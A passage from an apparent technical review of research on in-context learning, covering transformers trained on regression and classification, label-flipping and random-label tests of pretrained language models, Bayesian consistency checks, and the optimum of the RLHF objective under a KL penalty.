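Training started with an easier version of the problem, in which only five of the 20 input numbers were nonzero, and gradually made the rest nonzero too. With 20 numbers, this mainly saved time, but with 50, the loss barely fell in 500,000 steps without it.

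The outputs contain no noise, so 20 examples are enough to determine the 20 weights. From that point on, least squares, the standard method of fitting weights by minimising the squared error, makes no errors. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The network also stayed close to least squares with fewer than 20 examples, which are too few for any method to recover all the weights.

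Two results are strong evidence that the network did not simply look up a similar task from training. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training tasks would give an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times the network's own. They also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct lists of weights. The best match among those would give an error of about 0.5, but this second network's error on new tasks was still close to that of the original.

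### Prompts unlike those in training

A network that has learned regression in general should predict accurately on prompts from a different distribution than its training prompts. Garg and colleagues changed the prompts in several ways without retraining the network. Least squares would have zero error in every row below.

| Change to the prompt | Network's error after 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
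| Inputs vary in only 10 random directions | 0.0006 |
| Example inputs all share one pattern of plus and minus signs, and the query has another | 0.004 |
| Weights three times larger | 0.028 |
| Inputs twice as large | 0.043 |
| Inputs a third of the size | 0.30 |
| Inputs three times larger | 0.58 |

The result for sign patterns suggests that the network does not use a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the outputs of similar inputs, because no example was similar to the query. When the researchers chose a query at right angles to every example, so that the examples contained no information about it, the network's output was correctly close to zero. The network also shared a known flaw of least squares, whose error on noisy outputs peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of variables.

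The network was much less accurate when the inputs were far larger or smaller than in training, though rescaling the inputs does not affect least squares. It had learned a regression procedure that works on new functions, but only when the inputs are roughly the same size as in training. This is consistent with Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the Bayes gap, which grows in proportion to the shift in the inputs.

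The same method worked for more complex functions. Given 100 examples of a random decision tree, a transformer trained on such trees had an error of 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when the researchers gave it only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees depend on. The comparison favours the transformer because it had trained on millions of trees from the same distribution, while XGBoost had only the 100 examples. The gap shows the value of the prior that the transformer learned in training.

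Another transformer, trained on random two-layer neural networks, was as accurate as a two-layer network fitted to the prompt's examples by a form of gradient descent. It could also learn linear functions from a prompt, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples, although it was not trained specifically on them.

### Which algorithm the network resembles

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* looks particularly at prompts with too few examples to determine the weights, because the standard methods disagree there, which helps show which one a network resembles. Suppose a linear model has two weights and the prompt has one example, with input (1, 2) and output 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit this example, but for a new input (1, 0) they predict 5, 3 and 1. Least squares conventionally takes the smallest weights that fit, which are (1, 2), and predicts 1. A nearest-neighbour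 rule would predict 5, the output of the only example.

A 16-layer transformer trained on regression problems with eight variables made predictions close to those of least squares, with an average squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Its predictions were less close to those of nearest neighbours, one step of gradient descent, and ridge regression, a variant of least squares that penalises large weights.

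When the outputs contain noise, ridge regression becomes the ideal method. If the weights have variance $\tau^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the ideal estimate is

$$\hat w=\Big(X^\top X+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ holds the example inputs and $y$ their outputs. The earlier slope of 1.67, the posterior mean for the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), is this formula with one variable and both variances equal to 1. The researchers tried several values of $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$, and each time the penalty that best described the network's behaviour was the ideal one. Because the researchers knew the correct posterior, this is a fairly direct test of the Bayesian account.

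Smaller networks fell short of the ideal in a way that depended on their depth. On noiseless problems, a one-layer network was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. The algorithm a network uses for in-context learning may therefore depend on its size, even when the training data are the same.

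The researchers looked for the algorithm's intermediate results by training probes, small separate networks that predict a given quantity from the activations. The probes could recover $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, the order in which one would calculate them. Probes did much worse on a control network whose task never changed. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

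### How many tasks it takes

In the main experiments of both studies, every training sequence had new weights. The ideal predictor for the training data was therefore also ideal for new tasks, and favouring tasks seen in training gave a network no advantage. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made the two ideal predictors differ by drawing a fixed list of $M$ tasks and using only those in training.

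The ideal predictor for the training tasks is now the posterior predictive with those $M$ tasks as the only candidates, which has the lowest possible training loss. Ridge regression is ideal for new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. Suppose the training tasks have only the slopes −0.5 and 1, and the prompt again contains (1, 2) and (2, 4), with noise of variance 1. The posterior predictive puts nearly all its weight on the slope of 1, and further examples from the line $y=2x$ increase that weight. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 1.67, and its estimate approaches 2 as the examples accumulate.

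Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on problems with eight variables and up to 16 noisy examples. Each network saw about 128 million sequences, regardless of the number of training tasks. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the remembering predictor and did badly on new tasks. Those trained on more tasks began to outperform it on new ones. With $2^{15}$ (32,768) training tasks, the network matched ridge regression on new tasks, while the remembering predictor still did much worse. Remembering the training tasks would have given the network a lower training loss.

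When the researchers doubled or quadrupled the number of sequences per task, networks trained on lists of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks relied more on their list, as expected. Surprisingly, networks trained on 32,768 tasks or more moved closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues place a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and they found it at the same point whether they enlarged the batches or trained for more steps.

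They also tested whether the network might be remembering the list imprecisely. They spread each training task in the remembering predictor into a cloud of similar tasks, choosing the amount of spread that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed this predictor. The training tasks also didn't have to fill the space of possible tasks. As the number of variables rose from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold rose roughly in proportion, from about $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ to $2^{16}$ tasks, whereas the number needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

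The threshold was lower in a smaller network with four layers, at between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, also lowered the threshold but made the network less accurate. Both results suggest that a network is more likely to learn a general method when it is less able to store the list of tasks. If so, a set of tasks that produces a general learner in a small network might not do so in a larger one.

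### Looking at the prompt or relying on memory

In ordinary text, unlike in regression tasks, most words keep roughly the same meaning from one document to the next. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built similar stability into a task using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence shows eight images with their labels, then a ninth for the network to label. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can memorise it, which they call in-weights learning. If the character in the ninth image also appears among the first eight, the network can instead copy the label from there.

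Two tests distinguish these solutions. The test of in-context learning uses characters absent from training and assigns them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so the model can get the right answer only from the prompt. The test of in-weights learning uses familiar characters with their usual labels but leaves the queried character out of the examples.

Several properties of the training data increased in-context learning:

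- Burstiness, meaning that items come in clusters. In a bursty sequence, the queried character appeared three times among the examples.
- A large number of characters, each of them rare. Accuracy rose as the number went from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the images.
- Labels that varied between sequences but stayed constant within one, as the sense of an ambiguous word usually does within a document.
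- Variation among the drawings of a character, which made memorising harder.

These changes generally reduced in-weights learning, except when the distribution was skewed so that a few characters were very common and most were rare. When a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in natural languages, the same network both memorised the ten most common characters and read the labels of unfamiliar ones from the prompt. With more skew, in-context learning declined.

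Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters did not learn in context from these data. On Xie and colleagues' synthetic documents, however, LSTMs did better than transformers, so neither result supports a general ranking of the architectures. The skill was also narrow, and simpler than regression. A network can pass the in-context test, even with unfamiliar characters, by finding the example that looks most like the query and copying its label.

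### In-context learning can disappear

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. Accuracy on the in-context test rose to a peak and then declined, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling, so it did not reveal the decline. Nothing in the training data required the network to stop copying from the prompt, since copying was enough to solve every training sequence.

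Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline. More characters raised the peak and slowed the fall, and a moderately skewed distribution delayed both. More drawings per character also raised the peak but made the fall steeper. When the researchers replaced the images with 3,200 clusters of word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, in-context learning again appeared and then faded. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to stop the decline. The researchers ran each experiment only twice, but the pattern was the same across many settings.

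### A trade-off between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains why a network would first learn a general method that fits the training data less well, and later abandon it, as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The remembering predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks but has to store all of them, while the general predictor is simpler. If training favours simple solutions at first and gradually gives more weight to the evidence, the general predictor will come first and the remembering one may replace it.

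The paper treats the network's output as a mixture of the two predictors' outputs. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of the remembering predictor $M$ over the general predictor $G$ are

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\big[L_G-L_M\big]-\log 2\,\big[K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big].$$

$L_G$ and $L_M$ are the predictors' average losses on the training tasks. $K_G$ and $K_M$ are their complexities. The researchers estimated these by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor and taking the smallest file size. The exponent $1-\alpha$ accounts for networks learning less from each additional step. The remembering predictor makes up $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ of the mixture, and the general predictor makes up the rest.

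Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5, the complexity term is 20, and $\gamma$ times the loss gap is 0.1. The two predictors have equal shares when $0.1\sqrt N=20$, which happens at 40,000 steps. A longer list of tasks raises the complexity of remembering it. If the complexity term doubles to 40, the crossover moves to 160,000 steps. A longer list also brings the two predictors' losses closer together, and if that gap halves as well, the crossover moves to 640,000 steps. The general method may then keep the larger share throughout any practical training run. Under the formula, Raventós and colleagues' result and Singh and colleagues' result reflect the same boundary, the first by varying the number of tasks and the second by varying the length of training.

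The researchers tested the formula on regression, classification and predicting balls drawn from urns. For each of 72 combinations of task and network settings, they fitted only three constants, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to a group of 11 training runs. In regression, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions, including conditions left out of the fitting. It also correctly predicted that the crossover time would grow faster than the number of tasks. The fitted penalty on complexity was smaller in wider networks, which agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that larger networks need more tasks.

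The formula fits well given how few constants it has, but file size is a crude measure of what is complex for a transformer. The measure failed in three of the classification settings, and the researchers multiplied the general predictor's size by five to recover the fit. The tests also covered only sequences from the training tasks, so they do not directly check the formula on new tasks. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* and a 2025 study of regression by Carroll and colleagues reached a similar trade-off from different assumptions, which makes the general idea more credible than this particular formula.

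Raventós and colleagues called in-context learning above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the best predictor for the training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* argues that ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a broader prior, and that a learner that prefers simplicity could reasonably adopt it. The disagreement is mostly about which prior is meant.

The papers also disagree about what happens in the long run. Raventós and colleagues reported that networks above the threshold keep approaching ridge regression. The later paper found that its networks approached both ridge regression and the remembering predictor, but the remembering one faster, and concluded that the general method would probably fade eventually at every list length tested. Its main examples have 256 and 512 tasks, far below Raventós and colleagues' main threshold of at least 16,384,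 though the set-ups differ. Raventós and colleagues also trained their smaller network for two million steps and saw no reversal above its threshold. The prediction of eventual fading at high task diversity is therefore an extrapolation.

### From designed tasks to web text

The regression networks show that ordinary training on prediction can produce a model that can learn unfamiliar tasks, at least within one family of functions. This doesn't establish whether pretraining on web text produced such a model, because the training data differ in ways that affect the result.

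Every training sequence in the regression studies was a few-shot prompt, so the network practised the skill it was later tested on. Raventós and colleagues point out that web text contains very few examples in this format. Web text also has no agreed list of tasks to count, so we can't use a threshold of 32,768 regression problems to judge whether a language model's training was diverse enough. The web presumably contains far more kinds of task, but large language models also have far more capacity to memorise them, and these two factors had opposite effects in the small studies.

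The finding that in-context learning can fade during training is equally hard to extend to large language models. Singh and colleagues raise fading as a possible risk for small language models trained for unusually long. But their main experiment used only 32,000 images, so each image appeared at least 14,000 times on average over 50 million steps. Developers do not normally repeat web text nearly that often. Garg and colleagues left open how far large language models learn in this way, and only experiments on those models can answer that.

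## Tests of in-context learning in pretrained language models

Researchers usually test in-context learning in a pretrained language model by changing the examples in the prompt and measuring how the model's answers change. If the model uses the examples only to identify a task it already knows, wrong answers in them should do little harm as long as the task stays recognisable. If the model learns the rule from the examples, wrong answers in them should make its own answers wrong.

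Most of these tests use classification tasks. For these, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines task recognition as working out the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and task learning as working out which inputs go with which label. It reports that separate attention heads contribute to each. A theory in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) predicts that identifying the task matters more than learning it if pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks.

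### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 worked examples and replaced each label with one chosen at random from the task's possible labels. They used six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to 175 billion (the base version of GPT-3). The 26 datasets covered tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and multiple-choice questions, but they tested the two largest models on only six of them. They ran each model in two ways, predicting either the label from the input or the input from the label.

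Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models still generally did much better than with no examples. Other changes had larger effects. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. Scores also rose little after the first eight examples, much as nostalgebraist had observed of GPT-3.

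This is good evidence that task recognition provided most of the benefit on these datasets, but weak evidence that the models were unable to learn a new rule, because random labels don't contain one. Suppose a model starts with odds of 100 to 1 that a prompt uses ordinary sentiment labels and not reversed ones, and treats each label as 90% likely to follow whichever rule applies. Each label that fits the ordinary rule multiplies the odds by 9, and each reversed label divides them by 9. Sixteen random labels contain about eight of each, which leaves the odds near 100 to 1, so even an excellent learner would continue with the ordinary task. But three reversed labels in a row would bring the odds to about 7 to 1 in favour of the reversed rule.

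Min and colleagues also tried examples in which every label was wrong. In three out of four comparisons, the models kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples. In the fourth, the classification performance of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, fell by nearly 10%. Two of the first three comparisons used MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on few-shot prompts from many datasets. Random labels lowered its performance by less than one point. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the model more likely to ignore the pairing of inputs and labels. If so, training on few-shot prompts can strengthen task recognition without strengthening task learning.

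### Flipped and meaningless labels

In a flipped-label prompt, every positive review has the label "negative" and every negative review has the label "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used such prompts with 16 examples per class on six two-class datasets, and scored the answers against the original labels. A model that ignored the flip would keep its normal score, and one that learned the flipped rule perfectly would score close to 0%.

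Flipping the labels hardly changed the scores of small models. GPT-3's scores fell to about chance but not below it, even at 175 billion parameters. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it followed the flipped labels most of the time. That model belongs to the InstructGPT family, so its result may partly reflect post-training. But scores also fell as low as 31% for PaLM, a family of Google base models with up to 540 billion parameters. Pretraining alone can therefore produce a model that follows the examples in its prompt even when they reverse the usual meaning of the labels.

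The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much of their accuracy, but large ones lost little. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored around chance, while the largest scored well above it. Large enough models could also learn linear classification, where a weighted sum of numbers determines a meaningless label. This task is closer to the regression problems in the small-model studies than to any of Min and colleagues' tests.

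Each change isolates something different:

| Labels in the examples | What the test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Whether good scores require correct pairings | Whether the model could learn another rule |
| Flipped | Whether examples can outweigh the labels' usual meaning | Whether a failure comes from poor learning or a strong prior |
| Meaningless | Whether the model can learn a pairing without help from label names | Whether it already knew the categories |

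Success with flipped labels is also ambiguous, because a model could classify the review in the usual way and then give the opposite answer. It would have learned to match familiar categories with familiar words in a new way, which is more than recognising the ordinary task but much less than learning an unfamiliar rule.

The same study compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM was more accurate with meaningless labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size, but its accuracy with flipped labels never fell below chance. Instruction tuning apparently made the model better at learning new pairings but also more reliant on the usual meanings of labels. This training was supervised, so the result doesn't show what preference fine-tuning does.

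### Later tests of the size threshold

These experiments used models from 2022 and earlier, and later work makes the apparent size threshold look less certain. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using at most eight examples. On a set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched the flipped labels 52.6% of the time, about chance. Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts can't override label meanings in models of this size, partly because an "override rate" was zero in every test. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so it is always zero.

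The accuracy figures support the more modest conclusion that flipped examples had a large and growing effect on sentiment tasks, but eight were too few to establish the opposite rule. One flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. In a test of whether two questions are duplicates, eight flipped examples raised accuracy on the true labels from 40.6% to 71.6%, probably because the wrong answers helped the model recognise the task, as in Min and colleagues' experiments.

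With more examples, a model can fully learn flipped labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned flipped sentiment labels for financial text, though it needed substantially more examples than it needed to adopt a persona. The paper treats each example as evidence that shifts the model's belief, and activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's activations, as another influence on the same belief. The resulting formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out cases. This supports the idea that a model may fail to learn flipped labels because it has a strong prior and has seen too few examples.

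*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks that required understanding a text. The learning curves had the same general shape for the models that were not standard transformers. The evidence is that accuracy on the flipped labels rose with more examples, which is easier to achieve than a reversal of the model's predictions. On a two-label task, a model that is right 90% of the time with ordinary labels matches only 10% of the flipped ones, and it could raise that to 50% by guessing at random.

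The usual meanings of labels seem to influence predictions even when the context contains many examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) filled the context of LLaMA and Falcon models with examples, and the models usually still performed significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones. A conventional classifier trained from scratch would do equally well with both, because the two sets of examples contain the same information. The result fits a learner with a prior, but it fits an ideal Bayesian learner less well, because enough consistent examples should overwhelm any prior that doesn't rule out the flipped task.

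### Patterns made of random tokens

Label tests mostly keep familiar inputs and categories. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) removed both in *Illusion or Algorithm?* by building prompts from random tokens, which are very unlikely to have appeared in the same order in training. They tested Pythia base models of many sizes, at many points during pretraining. In one task, the prompt shows several rows of random words, each followed by the word from a particular position in the row. For example, the prompt might pair "lamp river nine" with "river" and "crane yes total" with "yes". The model then has to give the word from the same position in a new row. In another task, the model has to continue a random sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt, sometimes with unrelated tokens inserted in the middle.

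The models could follow such patterns, so memorised text can't explain all of their in-context learning. But they did worse when the patterns consisted of rarer tokens or when insertions obscured the repetition. A symbolic algorithm that outputs the second word would work equally well for any word, so Niu and colleagues place in-context learning somewhere between memorisation and such an algorithm. Garg and colleagues' regression network similarly worked on new functions but was much less accurate on inputs of an unusual size.

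This is better evidence than the flipped-label results that pretraining produces an algorithm that also works on unfamiliar tasks, because the content was new and the models had no post-training. But copying a sequence and picking out a word are simple operations, and ordinary text contains many repetitions that train a model to repeat things.

### Several learning problems in one prompt

A model that can learn within a prompt might also learn from one problem in the prompt how to approach the next. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, tested this by giving text-davinci-002 five learning problems in a row. In their first experiment, each problem was a "machine" that turned a number $x$ into a number $y$ by its own noisy linear rule, with five points per machine. The researchers chose slopes averaging −2 and intercepts averaging −100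 because the model initially favoured positive, increasing functions.

The model's errors fell as it saw more points from one machine, and also from one machine to the next. To find out why, the researchers collected its predictions for each new machine before showing it any of that machine's points. After two machines, these predictions already sloped downwards, and after three, the implied intercept had moved towards −100. On the first machine, the model matched or slightly outperformed a Bayesian linear regression, but the regression was at a disadvantage because its prior favoured slopes and intercepts near zero.

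The second experiment used pairs of slot machines in five imaginary casinos, with ten plays in each. The model's choices improved from casino to casino. Its estimate of the average reward fell from 545 points before the first casino to 6.5 by the end, much closer to the true average of zero. It also became more consistent in choosing the machine that had paid better so far, which suggests a change of strategy.

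In a third experiment, which used 42 real datasets, the model improved mostly in its first prediction for a new dataset, before it had seen any examples from that dataset. It had learned the range of plausible answers from the earlier datasets. The improvement was larger when the new data resembled the earlier data.

A Bayesian predictor would do something similar if it was uncertain about the family of tasks as well as the current task. Someone who tosses four coins from the same factory and finds that each lands heads about 80% of the time will expect roughly the same of a fifth before tossing it. This is a real form of learning about learning problems, and it is the closest behavioural tests come to showing an outer loop within the prompt. However, the model mostly gained a better starting point. The main sign that its learning procedure also improved comes from the slot machines, though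 a more accurate idea of the rewards could also make choices more consistent.

The experiments also provide little evidence about pretraining alone, because Wei and colleagues list text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model. GPT-4, another post-trained model, showed the same effect on the real datasets but was slightly less accurate than text-davinci-002, both with and without the earlier problems.

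### Whether forecasts are consistent

A model might learn from examples without weighing them as an ideal statistician would. Falck and colleagues tested this with the martingale property, under which a forecast must equal the weighted average of the forecasts that could follow it. Suppose a predictor gives heads a 0.75 chance on the next toss, and would move to 0.9 after heads and 0.6 after tails. The average of its next forecasts is

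$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.6=0.825.$$

The predictor can thus calculate, before the next toss, that its forecast will rise on average. This is inconsistent because the tosses are interchangeable, so the next toss and the one after it should have the same forecast, not 0.75 and 0.825. Moving to 0.8 after heads would make the forecasts consistent, since the average would then be 0.75.

Falck and colleagues explain why this matters with a drug trial that has results from 50 of its 100 patients. Suppose the company running the trial uses a language model to predict the other 50 results. If the prediction for a patient depends on whether the model predicts that patient's result first or last, the company has no principled way to choose between the predictions.

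The study tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Each model was shown 50 coin flips and then generated more, to check whether the average drifted. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100, models left that range more often. Long continuations are a harsh test because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong on each flip, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100.

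The results were worse with other data. When Falck and colleagues gave the models 100 numbers from a normal distribution and had them generate 50 more, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. In the coin experiment, uncertainty shrank more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than in a Bayesian model, while in Mistral and the larger GPT-3 it shrank at closer to the Bayesian rate.

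The exact Bayesian account therefore fails these tests, but a rough version does better, at least for coins and short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coins. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain this, but the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of tuning.

### Coin flips and forgetting

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared models' forecasts with Bayesian updates and reached a more favourable conclusion. Without any flips in the prompt, every model tested favoured heads. Stating how often a coin landed heads made little difference to base models, which generally still gave heads a 60% to 80% chance. Instruction-tuned models made somewhat better use of the statement. Showing actual flips worked better than describing the coin, and as few as three significantly improved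 the forecasts, though even a hundred did not remove the error completely. Larger Pythia models were no better at this than smaller ones, and the largest, with 12 billion parameters, was often worse.

The researchers then changed the coin partway through. The first 50 flips had a 0.75 chance of heads and the next 50 a 0.25 chance. They fitted each model's forecasts with a rule that keeps a running score for heads, $a$, and for tails, $b$, and shrinks both before each new flip:

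$$a\leftarrow\gamma a+I_H,\qquad b\leftarrow\gamma b+I_T,\qquad P(\text{heads})=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

$I_H$ is 1 if the flip was heads and 0 otherwise, and $I_T$ is defined the same way for tails. If $\gamma=1$, every flip counts equally, as in ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin. Lower values mean faster forgetting. After a very long run of heads, a single tail lowers the forecast of heads from nearly 1 to $\gamma$.

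| Model | Fitted $\gamma$, base version | Fitted $\gamma$, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

By this fit, after a long run of heads followed by one tail, the base Llama model would forecast heads with probability 0.88 and the tuned model with probability 0.47. If the coin's bias is fixed and every bias is equally likely beforehand, the correct forecast after 50 heads and one tail is $51/53$, or 0.96.

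Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates, and that most of their errors come from poor priors. The fitted values of $\gamma$ suggest that this overstates how closely the models follow Bayesian updates. When $\gamma$ is 0.47, the weights on all past flips add up to less than two full flips, which is too little memory to estimate the bias of a fixed coin. Some forgetting would be sensible in this test, since the coin changed and a predictor used to changing sources should favour recent evidence. The test can't show whether the models would forget as much with a fixed coin.

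The paper also states that instruction-tuned models generally forget faster, but this is true of only two of the three pairs. In the third, Mistral, the tuned model forgets much more slowly. The tuned versions may have gone through several stages of training, so the comparison doesn't show what preference fine-tuning contributed.

A newer benchmark, *BayesBench* (2026), shows models 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and asks for a prediction after each. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished more clearly between coins of different bias. But larger models were not reliably closer to the Bayesian answer. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved towards 0 or 1 when the correct forecast was far from either. Part of this overconfidence might arise because the benchmark asks the model to predict the next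 flip, and someone who believes that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should always answer "heads".

### Comparison with actual gradient descent

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested the other formal account. They distinguish the claim that some transformer weights can implement gradient descent on the examples from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. Von Oswald and colleagues' results support only the first claim.

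Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples from four text classification datasets in its prompt. They then fine-tuned the same model on the same examples and tested it without the examples in the prompt. If in-context learning and fine-tuning were equivalent, they would produce the same predictions, but the two methods differed in accuracy and in which words they made most probable. This was true whether the researchers fine-tuned the whole model or only part of a single layer. In-context learning was usually more accurate. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, fine-tuning on eight examples gave an accuracy of 42%. Fine-tuning on 512 examples gave 69%, roughly what in-context learning achieved with far fewer.

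Sensitivity to the order of examples is another argument against the view that in-context learning is gradient descent. Gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when researchers rearranged the examples in its prompt. The change was larger than in models fine-tuned with optimisers that can depend on order.

This is strong evidence that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B is not equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't rule out subtler versions of the idea. The forward pass might carry out a few gradient steps on some small internal model, and Shen and colleagues could test only a few guesses about where that model might be. They also fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples, while the theory usually concerns a handful of steps. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis. Their results are also compatible with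 Dherin and colleagues' identity, which equates context with a change of weights, because the identity allows each order of the examples to correspond to a different change.

### How much the failures matter

One reply to Falck and colleagues is that a model may be Bayesian with a prior that nobody has identified. An unusual prior about a coin's bias would not explain the violations, because Falck and colleagues found that after 50 flips, two very different priors of this kind gave practically the same range of acceptable results. A prior that allows for coins that change, or for sources that produce streaks, could explain the violations, and the forgetting in Gupta and colleagues' experiment fits this idea.

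But without further restrictions, this reply can accommodate any behaviour, because one can always treat the model's own distribution over sequences as the only task in the prior, which makes the model Bayesian by construction. The Bayesian account is testable only if researchers fix the prior in advance. They can derive it from known training data, as in the regression studies, or fit it on some prompts and then predict the model's answers to others, as *Belief Dynamics* does.

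Another reply is that a model can learn without making the best possible predictions. Neither Kirsch and colleagues' definition nor the looser one from Lampinen and colleagues requires them, so a model that forgets too quickly or depends on the order of its examples can still learn. These failures are evidence against the claims that it learns by exact Bayesian inference or by ordinary gradient descent.

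This reply doesn't show that pretrained models have a procedure that works on unfamiliar tasks, which the strongest claim requires. The most direct evidence for such a procedure in base models is PaLM's use of flipped labels and Pythia's completion of random patterns. Both go beyond recognising a known task, but each new rule differs only slightly from operations the model probably already had, such as classifying a review or copying a word.

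## Theories of what preference fine-tuning changes

If a base model can learn a rule from its prompt, preference fine-tuning could weaken that ability in two ways. It could lower the prior probability of unusual rules, so the model needs more examples before it follows one. Or it could damage the model's procedure for learning from examples. The RLHF objective is a good place to start because its ideal solution has an exact formula.

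### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the distribution over answers $\pi(y\mid x)$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

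To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. When this replaces $r$ in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

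Suppose Lambert's two explanations of the moon landing are the only possible answers, with a reward of 2 for the rocket answer and 1 for the Apollo answer, and the reference model gives the rocket answer 10% of the time. At the optimum, this rises to 23% if $\beta$ is 1, 45% if $\beta$ is 0.5 and more than 99.9% if $\beta$ is 0.1. An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

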